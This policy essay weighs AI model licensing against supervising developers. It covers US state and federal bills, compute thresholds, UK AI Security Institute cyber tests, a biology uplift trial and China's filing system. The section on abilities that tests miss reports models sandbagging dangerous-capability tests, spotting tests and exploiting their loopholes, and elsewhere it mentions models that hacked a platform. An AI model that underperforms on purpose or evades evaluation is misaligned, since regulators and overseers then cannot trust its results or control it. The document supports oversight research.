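In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Other proposals in Congress rely on different controls. A draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. This would amount to licensing only if developers also had to wait for approval. A narrower bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company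 to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026).

All of these faced political obstacles. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Congress had reached no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation, even though his administration had begun reviewing some models before release.

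The clearest support for licences now comes from researchers and campaigners, not from the companies that would have to apply for them. In a 2024 article in Science, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers urged governments to be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future models. The campaign group ControlAI wants licences for large training runs. Mark and Scher call requiring approval before training and release a sound policy, but do not say it should take priority over others.

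## The case for supervising developers instead of models or uses

A government could also supervise the few companies that build the most capable AI, whichever models they train and whoever uses them. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for this in July 2025. Several American states have since passed laws that partly work this way, and bills in Congress would add a power to stop a dangerous model. None of these would make developers apply for a licence.

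### Risks that belong to the company

Some dangers would not show up in a test of any model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give three examples. A developer might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or it might quietly abolish the internal checks that should prevent such failures.

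Other dangers come from combining models. Suppose a developer has one model that can carry out long tasks by itself but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker one that has this knowledge. An authority might reasonably approve both, yet the two together could help someone make a biological weapon. Several hundred small models working together could also be more dangerous than one large model, even if none of the small ones is large enough to need a review.

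An untrustworthy model can also compromise systems that an authority may have examined separately, if the developer uses it to train its successors or to watch for intruders. This worry was mostly hypothetical in 2025, but it is less so now that METR has found that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

Supervising the company also avoids the tedious legal question of when a changed model becomes a new one. Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and give them new tools, so a law based on models has to specify which of these changes need a fresh review. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the developer report, at regular intervals, any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found, and separately report any decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk.

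These examples show that reviewing models one at a time is not enough, but an authority would still have to test models to find out whether two of them are dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements would still concern models, as part of a wider review of the company.

### Banks and drugs

American law approves drugs one by one but supervises banks largely as companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this difference makes sense. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later. A bank offers its services continuously, so a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

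Advocates of supervising developers compare AI to banking. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users needs constant monitoring, since people keep finding ways around its safeguards and attackers can hide instructions in the web pages it reads. The comparison works well for models that run on their developers' computers, but an open-weight model is more like a pill, because the developer can't monitor or repair the copies that people have downloaded.

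Banking also shows that supervision can fail even when the supervisor knows about the problem. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough to get them fixed.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would put independent examiners inside AI companies, like those at large banks and nuclear power plants. Government agencies would first define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. This would give the examiners a standard to apply, which Ball and Ramakrishnan do not provide.

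### The billion-dollar trigger

In Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law, a company comes under supervision if it spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on broadly capable models counts, so a bank could spend any amount on software that detects card fraud without coming under supervision. The $1 billion figure is an example, and a law could set a different amount or count only spending on computing power.

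By one estimate, five to ten American companies were building frontier systems. Legislators can follow the finances of so few companies more easily than changes in training methods, which have made training compute a less reliable guide to capability. A high spending threshold also spares start-ups. A developer might try to stay under the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one.

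A firm that spent $200 million a year would fall below the threshold and go unsupervised, even if it found a much cheaper way to train models and could build something as dangerous as its larger rivals' products. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate once dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no "very good answer" for that situation. They put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure than in strict limits on possessing models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They maintain that the largest developers would need special supervision even then, which seems right, but it would be only part of a solution.

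In an endnote they consider adding any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities. This would cover the small firm, but they worry that it would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities.

### What a supervisor could do

Ball and Ramakrishnan say whom the law should cover but leave open how much it should require, partly because they may disagree with each other. They think developers should at least disclose their riskiest activities. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for dangerous decisions. The strictest version they mention resembles nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspections.

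If the law requires only disclosure, an official could learn that a model helps people make pathogens and still have no power to keep it off the market. Supervising companies therefore leaves open whether to require a licence. A government could license the company, as it does with banks, or supervise it without a licence.

### From SB 1047 to the state laws of 2026

American states have chosen to supervise developers without requiring a licence. California nearly adopted a stricter law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan before training, build in a way to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, but developers would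 have judged that risk themselves.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed.

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do |
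|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, take reasonable care, and pay for a yearly outside audit |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, send the state quarterly risk reports, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
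| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Register, publish a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Meet duties similar to California's and, from 2028, pay for a yearly independent audit |

The penalties have become smaller. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused serious harm could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it spent on computing power to train the model, a cap of at least several million dollars. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, according to *GUARDRAILS Act 2026 Explained*. New York's limit for a first violation is also $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company with billions in revenue could easily afford either fine, although it might care more about the publicity.

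Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies disclose. It was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can reveal that a company has ignored its own framework, but it is less useful if the framework is weak.

SB 53 combines a trigger based on the model with one based on the developer, since a developer's revenue matters only if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a mixture like this could be a sensible intermediate step. Revenue is a worse measure than research spending in one respect, because a well-funded company may spend billions on training before it earns much.

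Many campaigners think disclosure is no longer enough. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other groups asked for binding standards written by the government and for compulsory independent evaluations before a developer uses a model internally or releases it (ARI 2026). California is moving in a similar direction. In November it published recommendations for state-set standards and emergency shutdowns, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

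### A power to stop a model

Between disclosure and a licence lies a power to stop a particular model, much like the FDA's power to halt a drug trial.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed American proposal of this kind. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It followed a discussion draft from June, which defined large developers by revenue of more than $500 million, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill replaced this with a test that is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's, although it counts spending over three years instead of one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers:

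- Any developer that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report serious incidents. It would also have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks by the day of release.
- A developer with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.
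- A developer with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate.

The bill's licensing system covers the verification organisations, which would need a licence from a new official in the Commerce Department. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. Developers would still choose and hire the organisation that assesses them, as companies usually do with Europe's notified bodies, and the bill would protect that organisation from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. But the bill would require proof that the organisations are independent of the AI industry, and a yearly report to Congress on whether they really are.

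The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of any frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and must come from certain causes, such as a model helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Covering development and internal use is an advantage over the EU's AI Act, because people dispute whether the Act applies to models still in testing. A company that violated an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and criminal charges if it did so wilfully.

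Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on a developer on 1 March. The order takes effect at once. Before an order is served, the developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The provisional order expires by 15 April unless a final order replaces it. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

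The developer can generally go to court only after the final order, and filing a lawsuit does not suspend the order, so the company might lose about six weeks before a judge considers the case. That is a serious drawback, and the bill would give a political appointee considerable power over a company. However, the Secretary must explain each order in writing and send Congress a copy within three days.

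The trigger is the weakest part of the design. The bill defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" one but does not specify which test results would meet that definition. Bureau of AI makes a similar criticism of the emergency powers proposed in California and Congress, and adds that a shutdown procedure may fail if nobody has tried it.

### Where the federal bills stand

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on 23 July (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). In August, after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for a September committee session on the bill and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19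 November, with the full text to follow. The details above come from the July bill and may change.

The main dispute is about state laws. The July bill would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks, and its summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI. When the June draft appeared, ARI's president, Brad Carson, complained that it would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the July bill, points out that the bill also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections. The omission is odd because the law would depend on officials hearing about danger early.

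The SAFE AI Act would leave states free to go further. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors were still collecting comments on the text, so it is too early to compare its emergency power with the FRONTIER Act's.

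Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated over the draft that combines a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. Rozen (2026) first reported the talks for Reuters in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. A company could challenge a blocking decision in federal court. According to Stan, the senators had not settled how much power the government would have and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. One option would let the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions (Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

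*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September, and that it was unclear whether a bill would appear before the November election. A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

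### Who acts first and who bears the delay

A developer that needs a licence has to act first, so if the authority needs another two months, the developer and its future customers have to wait. With a blocking power, the government has to act first, and the model stays in use at the public's risk while officials gather evidence. The developer is delayed only if the government issues an order.

A blocking power would burden developers of ordinary models much less than a licence would. Most would never receive an order, whereas a licence requirement would delay every model above the threshold, including the harmless ones. However, a dangerous model may be available for days or weeks before anyone stops it, and even one day could be too long if the model is open-weight.

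How much this matters depends on what officials know before release. The FRONTIER Act would help with the largest companies, because their assessors could ask for records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary. For a smaller developer, the government might not see the first public report on a model until the day the model came out. Congress could require developers to submit their evidence 30 days before release, as drug companies do before a clinical trial, so that officials had time to read it.

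A staff shortage would also affect the two systems differently. A licensing office would build up a queue, and developers would complain loudly until someone hired more people. If the office could only block models, they would get through unexamined when it was overworked, and perhaps nobody would notice until one caused harm.

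## Can a dangerous model be identified before release?

A licensing law has to define which models need a licence, and an authority then has to decide which of those to approve. Lawmakers have mostly drawn the line by training compute, which is easy to estimate in advance but is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. The authority's decision depends on tests, which can show that a model is capable of something dangerous but can also fail to reveal a capability the model has.

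### How to estimate training compute

A rough estimate needs only two figures: the number of parameters, which are the values a model adjusts as it learns, and the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words it learns from. The usual formula is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train the model on one token. The computer first runs the text through the model to get a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

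Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, but only about a third of California's threshold of 10²⁶. A model with the same number of parameters would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold.

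According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), laws use compute mainly because it identifies potentially dangerous systems early and easily, though imperfectly. Compute is also somewhat related to a model's ability, and the research organisation Epoch AI considers it a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks.

### Why compute is becoming a poorer guide

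In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model below the EU's computing threshold could roughly match OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. Its model, R1, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many steps before answering. R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and the model it was built on was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for that training, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then used R1's answers to train far smaller models, some of which could run on a laptop.

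A model can gain ability after training. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a developer can let a model reason for longer, have it answer many times and keep the best result, or give it tools and a memory. None of this adds to training compute, and the thresholds in the AI Act and in President Biden's revoked executive order don't account for it. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that does much more computation per question. The real ratio probably differs a lot between tasks.

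Reinforcement learning makes total training compute harder to estimate. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, including those the developer throws away, so a formula that counts only the tokens the model learns from gives too low a figure. Synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, causes a similar problem because a small model can gain some of a large one's ability from it while its own training run uses little compute.

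Laws can count some of this extra work. Under a recital in the AI Act, the total should include the computing used for synthetic data and fine-tuning, and SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But a developer may not know how much computing was used to produce data it got from someone else's model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the figures companies report or find training runs they leave out.

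A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated quickly. The same paper estimates that training compute for the leading systems doubles about every six months. At that rate, a threshold that only the largest training run reaches today will be a tenth of the largest run in about 20 months.

### How many models are above each line

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the number must be considerably higher now. Far fewer had passed 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was one of them.

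These counts are partly guesswork, because many developers don't publish their training compute. To find large models from lesser-known companies, Epoch AI looked for benchmark scores as good as those of models it already knew to be above the compute threshold. Inferring compute from ability is reasonable for a survey but would be circular in a law that uses compute to infer ability. A licensing authority would have to require developers to disclose their training compute.

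GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and 45 to 148 with more than 10²⁶. It also considers a moving threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. That would bring in only about 14 to 16 new models a year, few enough for a small office to examine properly. But a model could fall outside the rules because a competitor had trained a larger one, even though the first model was no safer than before.

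### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds want them only to decide which models deserve a closer look, not to measure danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold is a sharp line. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations is hardly safer than one trained with 10²⁶. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well.

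That paper argues mainly for light duties such as registration, where a mistake leaves a developer with little more than a form to fill in. It accepts that rules restricting deployment would need a careful weighing of benefits against drawbacks, and a licence is such a rule. A licensing threshold would hold up harmless models above it until a decision was made and leave dangerous models below it untested.

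Both problems are manageable if the threshold determines only who has to report. An authority could require a short notification above a low threshold, select the models that need a full review, and keep a power, like the EU's, to review a smaller model if its test results are worrying. A trigger based on the developer's spending requires less calculation, but it doesn't show which of the company's models is dangerous.

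### Breaking into a company network

The best recent evidence on testing comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines leading models before and after release. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's earlier simulations contained a planted weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy had none, so a model had to discover its own way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

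AISI tested three OpenAI models, which worked without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the running times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

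Besides applying known techniques, the two successful models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its simulations before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them login details. The results therefore don't show that the models could break into a real company's network from outside or stay there undetected.

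AISI had also switched off the safeguards against hacking, which OpenAI keeps on for the public. Testing without them is the right way to find out what the model itself can do. A thief who stole the model would probably try to remove the safeguards, and the developer's own staff may work without some of them.

The results support the case for examining models, because the ability to break into networks existed before anyone had built a product for it.

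But the danger to the public also depends on a model's safeguards and who can use it. OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its highest cyber risk class, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems by itself, or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI said its results supported it. OpenAI released the model anyway, with tighter safeguards for the public and a more permissive version for approved security specialists. The earlier GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, and a determined attacker can try many times.

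A licensing authority would therefore have to assess both the bare model and the product with its safeguards. The assessment of the bare model matters most for theft, internal use and open-weight release, while the assessment of the product matters most for a service that runs on the developer's computers. A high score for dangerous abilities in the bare model would not by itself justify refusing a licence, unless the law treated some abilities as too dangerous to release under any safeguards.

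AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before the launch, so an authority could have had the results in time to act on them. This is encouraging for supporters of licences, but the simulation had taken five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time it was used. An authority would have to keep building harder tests before it knew which models would need them.

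Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the "elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%. An authority that relied only on Zero Energy would have seen a perfect score, while one that relied only on the elite tasks would have seen no difference between the two models. Oddly, GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. How hard a task is for people may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model, which makes it difficult to choose a pass mark.

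### Novices in a biology laboratory

The usual worry about biological weapons is that a model could help an untrained person do what only an expert can do now. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a harmless version of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

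The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials to request. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The virus was a type used in gene therapy and not known to cause disease.

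Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI may have helped people grow cells, since 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

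So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. They warn against treating the result as a worst case. The models are now more than a year old, and a trained biologist might have got more out of them.

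*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tests from about 5% to over 17%. An authority that used only written questions and coding tasks in 2025 would probably have overestimated how much the models could help a novice in the laboratory.

In the biology trial, a model's knowledge mattered less than its user's ability to apply it. This supports the view that the danger lies in the use. But a weapon maker would never apply for a use licence, so the result is a stronger argument for controls on laboratories and on companies that sell synthetic DNA. In a network attack, the model can carry out the work itself. On present evidence, the case for a model licence is therefore stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, though the biology results could change with better models or with robots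 that do the laboratory work.

### Abilities that tests miss

A test result shows the minimum a model can do, since it may do better with more time, different instructions or better tools. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more computation or different prompts. AISI also called the results for the two Astra models "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

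A model can also change after it is tested. In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an older simulation from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a 32-step attack that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of its 10 runs. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and was also the first to solve a simulation of an industrial control system. A licence for the first version would have been out of date within weeks unless it required new tests after such updates.

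Forecasts have done no better, which matters for any licence that comes before training. AISI measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models then exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If a specialised government institute has underestimated progress twice in a few months, the developers' forecasts that the *Certified Safe* scheme relies on could easily be wrong too, even if they are honest.

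Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. More than 100 experts contributed to the leading review of the subject, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). It concludes that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct" (quoted in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*). Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In one example, researchers told models that a high score on a test of dangerous abilities might lead to restrictions, and some of the models then scored lower than they could have (Intelligibberish, *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning*, 2026).

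Licensing could encourage the hiding of dangerous abilities, because a model found to have them could be restricted or refused a licence. A model that has learned to avoid restrictions might perform below its real ability on the tests, and a developer with a launch date to meet would also have a reason to hide what the model can do. The developer could do this without lying, by testing the model with poor instructions or too little computing time.

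An authority with full access to the model could make it harder for the model to hide dangerous abilities. It could repeat the developer's tests, make them look more like ordinary work, and briefly retrain the model on the dangerous task to see whether its score jumps. It could also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it detects when it is being tested. None of these methods is certain to work. They are far more intrusive than reading a company's report, and they would require staff with rare skills.

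A model can hide a dangerous ability by failing a test on purpose, but it can't fake a break-in that it is unable to carry out. Zero Energy's positive results are therefore more trustworthy than a negative result would have been. In tests of good behaviour, such as whether a model follows its instructions, a pass is less trustworthy than a failure, because the model could behave well only during the test.

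### The cost of mistakes

In an invented example, a licensing office receives 50 applications in a year, and 2 of the models are dangerous. Its test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The average results would be as follows.

| | Licensed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Safe models | 43.2 | 4.8 | 48 |
| All models | 43.6 | 6.4 | 50 |

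The office misses 0.4 dangerous models and blocks 4.8 safe ones. Three quarters of the models it blocks are safe, even though the test is right about most models, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. Developers would complain, with some justification, that most refusals were wrong, but without the test both dangerous models would have reached the public.

The average of 0.4 also does not show how often the system would fail. If the test's errors on the two dangerous models are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one gets a licence in a given year. If both models can recognise a test, the errors are probably not independent, and the office may miss both together.

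With a stricter pass mark, the office would miss fewer dangerous models but block more safe ones. If the test caught 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 30% of safe ones, the office would on average miss 0.1 dangerous models and block 14.4 safe ones. It would block 32 more safe models for each additional dangerous one it caught. That could be worth it if a dangerous model might kill thousands of people, but hardly if the likely harm was widespread ordinary fraud.

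A better approach is to treat a flag as a reason to look more closely. The office could spend most of its time on the 6.4 models that the test flags. If a second review cleared three quarters of the safe ones and made no mistakes about the dangerous ones, only 1.2 safe models would remain blocked. But the second review would not catch the 0.4 dangerous models that passed the first test, so the first test should be the stricter of the two.

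The compute threshold also affects how many dangerous models reach the market. If one of the two dangerous models falls below the threshold, the office never tests it, and the expected number of dangerous models on the market rises from 0.4 to 1.2. Testing the other models more carefully would not catch it.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody knows how often tests miss a dangerous model or flag a safe one. Researchers could measure this by secretly training some models to have a dangerous skill and hide it, then asking testers to pick them out from ordinary models. If independent teams caught nearly all of the altered models and rarely flagged the others, the case for a model licence would be much stronger. If they did little better than chance, a licence would mostly give false reassurance, and governments would do better to spend the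 money on defences and on monitoring use. The results would somewhat overstate testers' accuracy if planted skills were easier to find than ones that developed naturally.

For cyberattacks, AISI plans to test models separately from outside the network and from a foothold inside it, which will remove the doubt that the setup error caused. Running the same attack with the public safeguards on and human defenders at work would help even more. If skilled testers could still get the released product to break in, the safeguards would be a poor substitute for a check on the model. If they consistently failed, what the model can do without safeguards would matter mainly when someone could steal the model or its developer planned to publish it.

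Researchers need to repeat the biology laboratory trial with current models and far more participants, including trained biologists as well as novices. If the models help novices a lot, that would support restricting the models themselves. If they help only people who already have a laboratory and the skills to use it, that would instead support checks on who gets access, such as the approval OpenAI requires for its more permissive cyber model.

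The usefulness of the compute threshold would be the easiest thing to check. An authority could run the same tests on a sample of models above and below the threshold and count how many of the worrying results came from models below it.

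## Model approval in practice in China and the United States

China and the United States already hold back some AI products until officials have examined them. China has done this since 2023 under published rules, and tests mainly for political and other forbidden content. The United States began in June 2026 with a few models that might help hackers. It has no law written for this purpose and has not published its criteria.

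### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, cover services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must assess its security and complete a filing with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement applies to almost any public chatbot. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that a generative product needs one filing for the algorithm with the central CAC and another for the service with the provincial office.

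Despite its name, China's filing procedure is much closer to a licence than to a registration like that of an English café, which the council can't refuse. Chinese officials can ask for changes or leave an application pending, and a provider breaks the rules if it launches a public chatbot without completing the procedure.

A technical standard from February 2024, which a similar national standard replaced in November 2025, shows what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks, ranging from inciting people to overthrow the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider, or a third party it hires, checks samples of the training data and then tests the model's answers:

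- At least 90% of the answers to 1,000 or more general test questions must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. These include questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.

The provider submits the results with its filing. Officials also question the models themselves, as the Financial Times reported in 2024.

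These tests don't show whether a model can break into a computer network. Under the 2024 standard, providers were to watch for models that could write malware or help make biological weapons, but the standard included no test for either. Unlike an authority that tests for dangerous abilities, China can use exact pass marks because an official can read an answer and judge whether it is acceptable.

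The number of filed services grew from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025) in China Daily. CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) lists DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot among them. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* counts another 48 in January and February 2026. In Beijing, which has more filed models than any other Chinese city, the authorities offer companies individual guidance and have cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

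### What the filing covers and what escapes it

In China, companies must file when they offer a service to the public, but the assessment examines the model behind the service. Once a model has passed, an app that connects directly to it only needs to be registered with the local regulator. By the end of 2025, 435 apps or functions had registered, according to MLex. Under the 2024 standard, providers who used someone else's model were also supposed to choose one that had completed its filing. China therefore examines the model once and applies lighter checks to most products built on it, which saves work but can miss faults that appear only in a particular use.

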